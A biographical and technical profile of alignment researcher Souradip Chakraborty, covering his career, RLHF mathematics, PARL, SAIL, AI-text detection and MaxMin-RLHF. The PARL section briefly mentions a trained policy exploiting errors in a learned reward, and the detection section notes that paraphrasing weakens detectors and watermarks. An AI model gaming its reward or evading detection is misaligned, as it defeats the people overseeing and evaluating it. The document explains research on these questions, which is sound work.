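# Souradip Chakraborty: from industry data science to AI alignment research at the University of Maryland

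## Education, industry work and career to date

Souradip Chakraborty is a machine learning researcher who works on AI alignment, which means making AI systems behave as the people they serve want or intend. He spent three and a half years as a data scientist at Walmart Labs, the retailer's technology arm, before starting a doctorate in computer science at the University of Maryland, College Park, in autumn 2021. His early papers were on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards for its actions, often for use in robots. From 2023 he worked increasingly on language models.

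Chakraborty's thesis, *Principled Frameworks for AI Alignment* (2026), has two halves. The first covers changing a model's parameters after its initial training so that it better reflects what people prefer. The second covers steering the model while it produces an answer, without changing its parameters. This outline comes from the notice of his PhD defence, scheduled for 15 April 2026. The notice is also the last dated record of his position, and it lists him as a fifth-year doctoral student. It does not show that he passed or that Maryland has awarded the degree.

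Only one paper hints that Chakraborty has a permanent job at Google, and the evidence is weak. *HEART* (Pinto, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a paper on emotionally worded prompts, lists him under Google alone, while Gabriela Pinto appears under both Google and the University of Southern California. But affiliation lines usually record where people did the work, and Chakraborty already had a student position at Google in the spring of 2025. The listing fits a student placement about as well as a permanent post, so his position after April 2026 remains unclear.

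### From instrumentation to data science

The main source for the years before Maryland is Chakraborty's résumé, from about 2023. He studied for a bachelor's degree at Jadavpur University from 2010 to 2014, on a government scholarship. His subject was electronics and instrumentation engineering, which includes measuring and controlling physical processes. His earliest listed publication, from 2015 and with four co-authors, is about how to keep a system stable when the network between the controller and the machine drops some messages.

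From July 2014 until 2016 he was a research engineer at the engineering company Amec Foster Wheeler, where he worked on multivariate quality control for oil and gas. This method monitors many measurements together, because a fault can show up as an unusual combination of readings even when each one looks normal by itself.

He then took a master's degree in data science and machine learning at the Indian Statistical Institute in Bangalore (2016–2018), and by his account finished first in his class. From May to July 2017, he had a placement at the Australia and New Zealand Banking Group. The bank wanted to know where the Australian economy stood in its cycle, since that affects the risk of its mortgages. Chakraborty built an index for dating the cycle, then checked it on the US economy. He used a Hodrick–Prescott filter to build the index, a standard tool that splits an economic series into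 a slow trend and the swings around it.

### Walmart Labs, 2018–2021

Chakraborty joined Walmart Labs as a research data scientist in February 2018 and stayed until August 2021. He worked on product search, recommendations based on what a customer seemed to be looking for, sorting products into a hierarchy of categories, and judging the quality of a catalogue photograph without a clean copy to compare it with.

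One project estimated how much of each ingredient a food product contains. The estimated shares had to fit the data as closely as possible without being negative, and they had to add up to one. He used Lagrange multipliers, which add a weighted term for each constraint to the quantity being optimized. A similar technique, a penalty for straying from a limit, is also used in training language models.

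His résumé lists twelve patent entries, including one duplicate. Two of the eleven distinct entries have granted US patent numbers, two have the numbers of published applications, and seven have only Walmart's internal references. The phrase "several US patents" in his summary was therefore a little generous when the résumé was written, although some of the seven may have progressed since.

One of the two granted patents, US11669843B2, which he shares with Pranay Dugar, is titled "Automated planogram anomaly detection with Computer Vision". A planogram is a retailer's plan of which product goes where on a shelf. To check a shelf against its plan from a photograph, a system has to locate and identify the items, then flag gaps and misplaced goods. Stores otherwise need people to walk the aisles and look. His two published applications also cover planogram compliance and inventory management,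 so shelf images were a sustained line of work.

Chakraborty's résumé also lists an impact on "hundreds of millions of users" for this period. Walmart is large enough that anything built into its search or catalogue could plausibly reach that many people, but Chakraborty gives no measurement to support the figure, so it's better read as the size of the customer base than as a result.

### BioMedBERT and FairMixRep

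In 2020, while still at Walmart, Chakraborty published five conference and workshop papers, according to his page on dblp, a computer science bibliography. His best-known side project from that year, *BioMedBERT* (Chakraborty, Bisong and colleagues, 2020), came out of the pandemic and aimed to help biomedical researchers who could no longer keep up with the number of new papers.

They started with BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. BERT learns by predicting hidden words in a text, and in the process it learns to represent each word's meaning in context as numbers. A model trained on biomedical text should handle terms like "spike protein" better than one trained on general prose. BioMedBERT could be used for question answering, which means finding the answer to a question in a text, and for information retrieval, where it helps to rank documents by how well they match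 a query. Retrieval is the more useful of the two for someone who has thousands of papers and doesn't know which to read.

Chakraborty describes the project as part of an effort called "AI vs COVID-19", with Google Research as advisers, and hoped it would help scientists discover drugs. He reports no drug found that way in his résumé. He lists the project there under the heading "Google Developer Expert" with the dates February to July 2018, which are too early for work on COVID-19; elsewhere in the résumé he dates that title to 2019. Google gives the title to outside developers, not employees, in recognition of their work. Chakraborty explains on an older home page that he received it for open-source contributions and mentoring.

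FairMixRep, a workshop paper from the same year, is his earliest listed work with fairness in the title. He wrote it with Ekansh Verma, Saswata Sahoo and Jyotishka Datta. It is about representation learning, which turns each record in a dataset into a list of numbers that other programs can use. The records in this case mix categories, such as occupation, with quantities, such as income. A fairness constraint in this kind of work typically limits how much a sensitive attribute, such as sex, can influence those numbers or be inferred from them.

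MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty's later method, trains a language model on the preferences of people who disagree. In both public outlines of his thesis, he credits the idea to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, rather than to his earlier work.

### Maryland, and the people he worked with

Chakraborty entered Maryland's doctoral programme on a Dean's Fellowship, advised by Furong Huang and Dinesh Manocha. Manocha's interests include robotics, computer graphics and scientific computing, and he had supervised 46 doctoral dissertations by late 2025, according to the author biography in *Accelerated, Memory-Efficient Far-Field Scattering Computation with Monte Carlo SBR* (2025). Huang was to chair the examining committee at Chakraborty's defence, with Manocha as co-chair.

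Of the 18 conference papers that dblp lists for Chakraborty from 2022 to 2025, Amrit Singh Bedi is on 13, more than either of Chakraborty's advisers, Manocha (12) and Huang (11). According to UCF's *Amrit Singh Bedi* page, Bedi was a research associate at the US Army Research Laboratory from 2019 to 2022 and a research assistant professor at Maryland before moving to the University of Central Florida. He is now an assistant professor there and also lists an adjunct post at Maryland for 2026 to 2029. Bedi and Pratap Tokekar, a co-author on several of the robotics papers, also sat on Chakraborty's examining committee.

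Two other frequent co-authors are Alec Koppel of JPMorgan, whom the résumé lists as Chakraborty's mentor, and Mengdi Wang, a professor at Princeton. Koppel is on seven of the 18 papers and Wang is on six. Because the group is so stable, it is hard to tell from the outside who contributed which idea, and credit for the methods belongs to the teams.

Chakraborty is first author on all three of his conference papers from 2023 and on four of the five from 2024, including MaxMin-RLHF and PARL, which addresses how a model's training changes the data it learns from. In 2025 he is first author on one of eight. This pattern is common late in a doctorate, when students start helping with other people's projects. Author order is a rough guide to who led a paper, and by that measure the 2023–2024 papers are the best evidence of what he does when he leads.

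Chakraborty's descriptions of his research changed over the same years. On his older home page, from his third year, he describes his work as trustworthy reinforcement learning for robotics, healthcare and finance. By the spring of 2025, his subject had become the alignment of AI agents. In his thesis proposal of 18 April 2025, *A Principled Approach to AI Alignment*, Chakraborty (2025) planned a thesis around three methods, only one of which steered a model during generation. A year later, steering during generation made up half of the thesis.

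Part of the growth came from work with companies. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for letting several language models take turns within a single answer, lists the work as part of an internship at JPMorgan AI Research. The paper doesn't date the internship, but submissions for ICLR 2025, where it appeared, closed the previous autumn, so the internship probably began in 2024 or earlier. By the time of the proposal, Chakraborty was a part-time student researcher at Google. *Review, Refine, Repeat* (Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same month on having AI agents revise their own output, lists his affiliations as Google and Maryland.

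The two Outstanding Paper Awards listed in Chakraborty's defence notice came from workshops held alongside the NeurIPS conference, TSRML in 2022 and AdvML-Frontiers in 2024, not the main conference. Xiangyu Liu was first author of the 2022 paper, about attacks on systems of several learning agents. Chakraborty also received reviewing awards from NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023 and from AISTATS, a statistics and machine learning conference, in 2023.

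### The ideas behind the later work

Research on robots and language models can use the same vocabulary, so moving from one to the other is a smaller change than it sounds. A **policy** is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. A robot's policy might turn a camera image into a steering command. For a language model, Chakraborty and colleagues define the current state as the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action as the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The policy is the probability the model gives to each possible token. After "The capital of France is", a good policy puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

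A **reward** is a number that measures how good an outcome is. A robot might get 1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise. But nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tries to address this problem.

RLHF usually has three steps. Developers first train the language model to imitate good example answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score well. Chakraborty and colleagues count only the last two steps as RLHF. For example, suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. Answer A is a short list of steps, and answer B is a rambling history of stain removal. If 73 people in 100 prefer A, the reward model should score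 A higher, and the language model should learn to write more like A.

How much higher? The usual answer is the **Bradley-Terry model**, which turns a difference between two rewards into a probability of preference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises answer A's chance to about 73%, so in the wine example the reward model should learn a gap of about 1. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, because only the gap matters. Fitting the reward model amounts to logistic regression on these gaps. In 2019, Chakraborty wrote a popular blog post on which error measure to use for logistic regression.

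The formula assumes that each answer has one reward, whoever is judging. If 27 people in 100 prefer B, the model treats their choices as noise in a single shared taste, even if those 27 consistently want something different from everyone else.

The last step needs a brake. A reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that chases its score too hard can find odd answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a **KL penalty**, a cost for moving the policy $\pi$ away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model from the first step. Training then looks for the policy with the highest value of

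$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first term is the average reward. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes it. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

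Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes A 73% of the time, which raises the average reward by 0.23 and incurs a penalty of 0.11 for departing from the reference model. Always writing A would raise the average reward by 0.5 but incur a penalty of 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy writes A more than 99.99% of the time, so the 27 people in 100 who preferred B almost never get the answer they wanted.

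**Total variation distance** is another way of measuring how far apart two sets of probabilities lie. It is the largest difference in probability that they give to the same event:

$$TV(P, Q) = \max_E |P(E) - Q(E)| = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, the reference model writes A 50% of the time and the trained model 73%, so the total variation distance is 0.23. This distance always lies between 0, for identical distributions, and 1, for distributions with no overlap, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit and changes if the two distributions swap places. Total variation also determines how well someone can guess which model wrote an answer. If a coin toss decides which of the two models writes a single answer, the best possible guesser is right with probability $(1 + TV)/2$, which here is 61.5%.

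## From robot learning to human feedback, 2021–2024

Chakraborty's first papers at Maryland were about robots that rarely receive a reward. Giving a robot arm a reward of 1 for opening a door and 0 for everything else is much easier than writing a formula that scores every movement along the way. But the arm gets 0 until it first opens the door by chance, so it has nothing to learn from before then.

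### Exploring with heavy tails

Engineers usually get round this by adding rewards for intermediate steps or by supplying expert demonstrations. Chakraborty's group changed how the robot picks its actions. When an action is a continuous quantity, such as the force on a joint, a policy normally computes a mean and then samples around it from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Gaussian samples rarely stray far. An action more than five standard deviations from the mean turns up about once in 1.7 million tries. The group used the Cauchy distribution instead, whose density around a mean $\mu$ with scale $\sigma$ is

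$$p(a) = \frac{1}{\pi\sigma\left[1 + \left((a-\mu)/\sigma\right)^2\right]}$$

Here an action more than five scale units from the mean turns up about once in eight tries. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

*On the Hidden Biases of Policy Mirror Ascent in Continuous Action Spaces* (Bedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the benefit with a car between two hills. A spot on the nearer hill gives a reward of 10, the top of the higher, more distant hill gives 500, and moving uses energy. A policy that stays close to its mean tends to find the smaller reward and stop there. In their test, the gradient of one Gaussian method shrank to zero while its reward stayed low, so it had stopped learning with a poor policy.

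The drawback is that extreme actions make the estimated gradient unstable from one update to the next. Bedi and colleagues smooth the estimates over time and limit how far each update can move the policy. They prove that the method converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but this may not be the best policy.

In *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Continuous Control Robotics via Heavy-Tailed Policies* (2022), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues tried a related method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earned a reward only after moving more than two units forward. After 400 training iterations, the Cauchy policy kept hopping for 500 steps and the Gaussian policy for 50. But the Hopper runs used demonstrations, although the team presents the method as one that doesn't need them. The method's smoothing step also works only if the noise in successive gradient estimates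 largely cancels, which the team assumes. The team acknowledges that it has no proof of convergence.

### PARL: when the reward changes its own data

Better exploration doesn't help if the reward is wrong. In *PARL* (2023, published at the ICLR conference in 2024), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues turned to rewards learned from human comparisons. In robotics, RLHF usually runs as a loop in which the robot trains on the current reward, people compare clips of its behaviour, and developers refit the reward to those choices.

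However, the clips people compare depend on the reward model. If the first model gives a higher reward for moving the arm close to the door handle, the robot learns to hover there, and people then compare clips of hovering. Ordinary RLHF doesn't account for this dependence when it refits the reward model.

PARL includes the dependence by writing RLHF as a **bilevel optimization** problem, whose objective depends on the solution of a second problem nested inside it:

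$$\max_{\nu}\; G(\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau_0,\tau_1 \sim \rho(\cdot\,;\,\theta^*(\nu)),\; y}\left[f_\nu(\tau_0,\tau_1,y)\right]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\nu) = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \rho(\cdot\,;\,\theta)}\left[\sum_h \gamma^h r_\nu(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

The second line is the inner problem, which is to find the policy parameters $\theta$ that maximize the reward when the reward function has parameters $\nu$. The factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. In the outer problem, on the first line, the best policy for that reward function produces two clips, $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$, and a person chooses between them. The choice is $y$, and $f_\nu$ is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to it under the Bradley-Terry formula.

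Changing $\nu$ therefore affects the outer objective in two ways, and its gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\nu G = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\nu f_\nu\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[f_\nu \, \nabla_\nu \log \rho(\tau_0,\tau_1;\theta^*(\nu))\right]$$

The first term improves the reward model's predictions on the current clips. The second term, which earlier methods omit, accounts for changes in the clips.

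In principle, the extra term can favour varied behaviour over good behaviour, because the outer objective measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices, not how much they like the robot's behaviour. If a robot opens the door perfectly every time, nobody can rank the resulting pairs, so the best possible prediction is 50% and $f_\nu$ averages about −0.69. If it alternates between opening the door and falling over, the pairs are easy to rank and $f_\nu$ is close to 0. Variety is useful early in training, when the reward model still has a lot to learn, but less desirable later.

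Computing the term requires knowing how the best policy moves when the reward changes. Let $V$ be the expected total reward in the inner problem. At the best policy, the gradient of $V$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero, and it must stay zero as $\nu$ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\nabla_\nu \theta^*(\nu) = -\nabla^2_{\nu\theta} V \left(\nabla^2_{\theta} V\right)^{-1}$$

For example, if $V = 3\nu\theta - \theta^2/2$, the mixed derivative is 3 and the curvature in $\theta$ is −1, so the best $\theta$ rises by 3 for each unit increase in $\nu$. Solving directly gives the same answer, $\theta^* = 3\nu$.

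The team's algorithm, A-PARL, works as follows:

1. Start with an initial reward model and policy.
2. Improve the policy for $K$ steps under the current reward, and use the result as a stand-in for the best policy.
3. Sample clips from this policy and collect comparisons.
4. Estimate both terms of the gradient and update the reward model.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after $T$ rounds.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the outer objective falls in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ counts reward updates but not policy updates. In their proof, the inner loop grows by one step each round, so 100 rounds take 5,050 policy updates.

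The proof also needs strong assumptions. It assumes exact gradients and second derivatives, which a real robot can only estimate from samples. It also requires the inner problem to have a single best solution, with curvature that is never zero, because otherwise the inverse above doesn't exist. The team argues that softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into a probability, can meet this condition. But the simplest softmax policy has a separate score for every action in every state, and adding 5 to all the scores in one state doesn't change its behaviour. The curvature in that direction is therefore zero, and there are many equally good solutions.

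The formula for the curvature of $V$ also contains a mistake, similar to the one the team found in earlier work. It leaves out the effect of $\theta$ on which clips occur. For example, in a one-step task with two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0, a policy might pick the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ the true curvature is 0, but the formula gives −0.125. The mistake may not have affected the experiments, because they used first-order approximations, but this also means they didn't test exactly the algorithm in the proof.

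### How A-PARL performed

The main comparison covers three simulated tasks: Walker, in which a two-legged robot has to move forward without falling, and DoorOpen and ButtonPress, which use a robot arm. The team averaged the results over five random seeds. Simulated teachers, rather than people, compared clips using the task's true reward, with some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes added to imitate human raters.

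One baseline was PEBBLE, an earlier method for learning from comparisons. The other was PEBBLE with SURF, which supplements the comparisons with unlabelled and altered clips. A-PARL performed nearly as well as a robot trained on the true reward, and reached that level faster than either baseline. It needed up to 63% fewer samples than the method it was compared with, though Chakraborty and colleagues don't say which task this figure applies to. They also limited the number of altered clips available to SURF, and acknowledge that more and better ones could improve it significantly. The comparison with plain PEBBLE is therefore more informative.

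In one illustration, after 500,000 environment steps, the robot arm trained with A-PARL opened the door while the one trained with PEBBLE got stuck. The team used this to check that its policy had learned the task and wasn't exploiting errors in the learned reward. The check is useful, but a few clips can't rule out such exploitation in general.

In the paper, Chakraborty and his co-authors also write, "Potentially misaligned agents pose a severe risk to society". Their example is a self-driving car that learns to arrive as quickly as possible and neglects safety.

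### SAIL: the same idea for language models

PARL's method can't be applied directly to language models because a model with a billion parameters has a second-derivative matrix with $10^{18}$ entries, far too many to store or invert. In *SAIL*, Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found a way to avoid the matrix. They also wrote that the approximations in PARL "can be arbitrarily bad". Chakraborty shared first authorship with Mucong Ding.

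The solution relies on the KL penalty. Turning round the formula for the best policy under that penalty gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two of them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method from 2023, uses this to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ding and colleagues put the same expression into the bilevel problem, and the inner problem disappears:

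$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y_w, y_l \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. DPO has the same expression in brackets but takes its answers from a fixed dataset. In SAIL the model being trained also generates answers, so the gradient again has an extra term for how the data changes.

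The new answers still need to be compared, and SAIL can use the model itself for this, since the expression inside $\sigma$ implies a preference between any two answers. Ding and colleagues mix these preferences with the original human data, which limits how far the model can drift by training on its own preferences.

They tested three versions. The first keeps the dataset's answers and adds the model's own labels. The second uses the model's own answers and labels, and the third uses its own answers with labels from a separate reward model. On Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small model, these versions improved the win rate over DPO by 3.9%, 11.6% and 11.4% respectively, and increased training time by 12%, 86% and 189%. Only the first version's training time fits the abstract's phrase "minimal computational overhead".

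For two larger models, the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the preferred answer in the dataset.

| Model | Before training | DPO | SAIL: own labels | SAIL: own answers and labels | SAIL: own answers, reward model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 31.3% | 34.2% | 40.9% | 46.7% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 34.0% | 39.1% | 36.4% | 50.4% | 47.2% |

The second version did best on both models and didn't need a separate reward model. Ding and colleagues conclude that all three versions beat DPO on win rate, but the first did worse than DPO on Llama-3. Results were closer on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, where the second version raised Phi-3's average from 8.44 under DPO to 8.55 and Llama-3's from 8.05 to 8.33.

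DPO is also a fairly easy baseline to beat, because it never trains on new answers. Iterative DPO does, but the team left it out because of the compute it requires. So it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from fresh answers and how much from the extra gradient terms. There is some evidence that the extra terms helped, since a modest weight on them worked best when the team tried a range of settings on the small model.

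Ding and colleagues also claimed that their procedure provably converges. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* that a formal analysis had been missing. They found that SAIL's objective isn't guaranteed to be strongly concave, meaning shaped like a single dome on which every uphill path leads to the top. After adding a reverse KL penalty, they proved convergence within a bounded range of parameters. Their version also outperformed SAIL on simulated robots and language models.

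### Can anyone detect AI-written text?

Chakraborty had already started working on language models before PARL, on a different problem. In March 2023, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that detectors face a mathematical limit. They measured a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For any detector,

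$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

where $TV$ is the total variation distance between machine and human text. If the distance is 0.1, no detector can score above 0.595. As models get better at imitating people the distance shrinks, and the limit falls towards 0.5.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied a month later in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). They accepted the bound but pointed out that a detector often has more than one text to analyze. For example, someone checking whether a Twitter account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts.

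Coin tosses illustrate why this helps. Suppose a machine's coin lands heads 55% of the time and a person's 45%, so the distance is 0.1. After one toss, the best guess about whose coin it is will be right 55% of the time. Guessing "machine" when most tosses are heads is right about 84% of the time after 100 tosses, and more than 99.9% after 1,000. Each toss provides equally weak evidence, but it adds up over many tosses while the noise partly cancels.

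For independent samples at distance $\delta$, Chakraborty and colleagues give the number needed to reach an AUROC of $\epsilon$ as

$$n = \Omega\left(\frac{1}{\delta^2} \log \frac{1}{1-\epsilon}\right)$$

Halving the distance therefore quadruples the amount of text needed. Strictly, $\Omega$ denotes a minimum, but showing that detection is possible requires an amount that is sufficient. The coin argument gives a sufficient amount of the same form by counting the feature whose frequency differs most between the two sources.

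Sentences in a document aren't independent, though. A second theorem sorts the samples into groups, such as topics, that are independent of each other. Group $j$ has $c_j$ samples that depend on one another with strength $\rho_j$, and the main extra cost is

$$\frac{1}{\delta} \sum_j (c_j - 1)\rho_j$$

The team concludes that detection remains possible at any distance above zero. Its formula doesn't show this, because the sum grows with the text. With groups of ten and the same $\rho$ throughout, the formula requires an extra $0.9\rho n/\delta$ of text. Once $\rho$ is about as large as $\delta$, the required amount of text grows as fast as the text itself, and no amount is guaranteed to be enough. A simpler argument supports the conclusion, since a detector can keep one sentence from each group and discard the rest, though it then needs ten times as much text.

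A more serious problem is that all the posts on an account come from the same writer. The theory compares machine text with human writing in general, but individual people have habits. Longer samples reduce random errors, but they can also strengthen a false accusation caused by those habits. If one person's coin lands heads 55% of the time, more tosses only increase the detector's confidence that this person is a machine.

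The experiments support the main point about length. Chakraborty and colleagues had language models continue news articles and Wikipedia passages from their first 50 tokens. As the text grew longer, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 50% to 90%. Giving a simple classifier two independent passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a second passage should raise it only to about 81%, so something else probably helped too, perhaps the new training set of paired passages.

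Paraphrasing machine-generated text with an open-source tool cut detection performance by about 15%, though longer texts remained easier to detect. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a 2023 survey, describes similar evidence for watermarks, which are statistical patterns that developers build into a model's output. Paraphrasing weakened the pattern, but it became detectable again with enough text.

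The two sides' mathematical results are compatible. A teacher with a single short essay faces the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues described, while a platform with thousands of posts from one account has much more evidence. How well detectors handle deliberate evasion is still in dispute. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) reported that rewriting still sharply reduced the performance of eight deployed detectors. More text can make up for such a drop only if the rewritten text still differs from human writing, and each halving of that difference again quadruples the amount of text required.

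## MaxMin-RLHF: training one model for people who disagree

PARL and SAIL learn a single reward, so they treat disagreement between people as noise. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argued in *MaxMin-RLHF* that this can "subdue the preferences or opinions of minority groups". Their method, presented at the ICML conference, learns one reward model per group of people and trains the policy to raise the score of the worst-off group.

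### What a single reward model learns

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer A with probability 0.1. In the pooled data, A wins this share of comparisons:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

A reward model trained on these comparisons puts A ahead by $\ln(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$. The majority's own gap is 2.20 and the minority's is −2.20, so the model fits neither group. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, in general, training error is lowest when the model's predicted preference is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data.

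This is an average of probabilities, not of rewards, and the two averages can favour different responses. If 80% of raters prefer A to B with probability 0.65 and the other 20% do so with probability 0.01, the pooled preference for A is 0.522 and the model favours A. But the minority prefers B so strongly that B's average reward is 0.42 higher. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that nobody can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* (ICML 2026) concludes that the standard approach gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

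With three or more answers, a single reward may not even match people's average preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of the pooled choices favour A over B, two-thirds favour B over C, and two-thirds favour C over A. A reward that matches the first two majorities must rank A above C, which contradicts the third.

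But pooling isn't always bad for minorities. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an unrestricted reward model ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. This favours compromises that few people object to, if the data contains any. Many developers treat minorities more harshly by replacing each split vote with the majority's choice before training, which turns a 74% majority into 100%.

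### The lower bound and its proof

Chakraborty and colleagues measure the harm to a group by its alignment gap. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be the average reward that group $u$ gets from policy $\pi$, minus the KL penalty, and let $\pi_u^*$ be the policy that maximizes it. The gap is $F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi)$. For a policy trained on a single pooled reward, the proof of their Theorem 1 arrives at

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda\, \varepsilon\, (1-\eta(u))}{64\, L\, \beta^2 D^2}$$

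$\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the data, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. $\varepsilon$ measures how much the group's preferences differ from everyone else's, in total variation distance. The other symbols describe the model. $D$ limits the size of the features it uses to score answers, $\lambda$ measures how well those features distinguish answers, and $L$ grows as the least likely answer gets rarer. A group loses more when its tastes are unusual and its share is small. In the 80/20 example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, so $\varepsilon(1-\eta(u))$ is 0.64 for the minority and 0.16 for the majority.

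Two readers, thanked in the published paper, found a bug in an earlier proof of Lemma 1, on which the theorem depends. According to the earlier lemma, the pooled reward must differ from a group's own reward by an amount that grows with the group's average distance from the others. Three equal groups that prefer A with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 are a counterexample. Their pooled preference is 0.5, which exactly matches the middle group's own preference despite that group's distance from the other two. The published lemma guarantees a gap only for an outlying group.

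The last step of the published proof should square the lemma's bound, $\varepsilon(1-\eta(u))/4D$, but still squares only the denominator. Squaring the numerator as well would shrink the minority's 0.64 to 0.41 and the majority's 0.16 to 0.03. The proof also drops the constants that make each policy's probabilities add up to one, so the exact size of the bound isn't reliable.

The general conclusion survives, because the gap has a simple exact form:

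$$F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_u^*)$$

It is zero only if the policy is the group's own ideal. But this applies to every policy, including one trained with MaxMin. When two groups have different ideals, no single model can bring both gaps to zero. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that writes A and B equally often, the example gives these gaps:

| Policy | Writes A | Majority's gap | Minority's gap |
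|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's ideal | 90% | 0 | 1.76 |
| Single pooled reward | 74% | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Even mix | 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Minority's ideal | 10% | 1.76 | 0 |

Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem is better read as a limit on how well one model can serve everyone than as an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF, which is what they call it. The choice of method determines whom the model serves less well. Moving from the pooled reward to the even mix more than halves the minority's gap but raises the average gap across all raters from 0.31 to 0.51.

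### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The method takes its goal from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Their averages are equal, but the egalitarian rule picks the first. MaxMin-RLHF applies the rule to groups:

$$\max_\pi \left( \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_u(y)] \right) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

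The algorithm first sorts the raters and then trains the policy:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with a reward model for each.
2. Put each rater in the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices.
3. Refit each reward model to its own group's comparisons, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until they converge.
4. Calculate each group's average reward under the current policy, and find the lowest.
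5. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.
6. Go back to step 4.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit a model when the data doesn't show which group each observation came from. In the example, if a rater chose A three times and B once, those choices are 81 times as likely under the majority's model as under the minority's, so the algorithm puts that rater in the majority.

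The algorithm doesn't need to know anyone's age or politics, but it needs several comparisons from each rater. With only one each, it would put everyone who chose A in one group and everyone who chose B in the other. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that adding raters doesn't solve this problem. If half the population wants the opposite of the other half, every comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared. They also show that asking each rater to choose among three answers can reveal the groups, under mild conditions. Halpern and colleagues describe similar results for two comparisons per rater.

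The rule works especially well in a toy example from the MaxMin paper, where a robot delivers goods on a grid to two groups. Each group gets a reward only if the robot visits it. The lower of the two rewards stays at zero until the robot visits both groups, so the policy learns a route that serves both, even if one group's reward is much larger.

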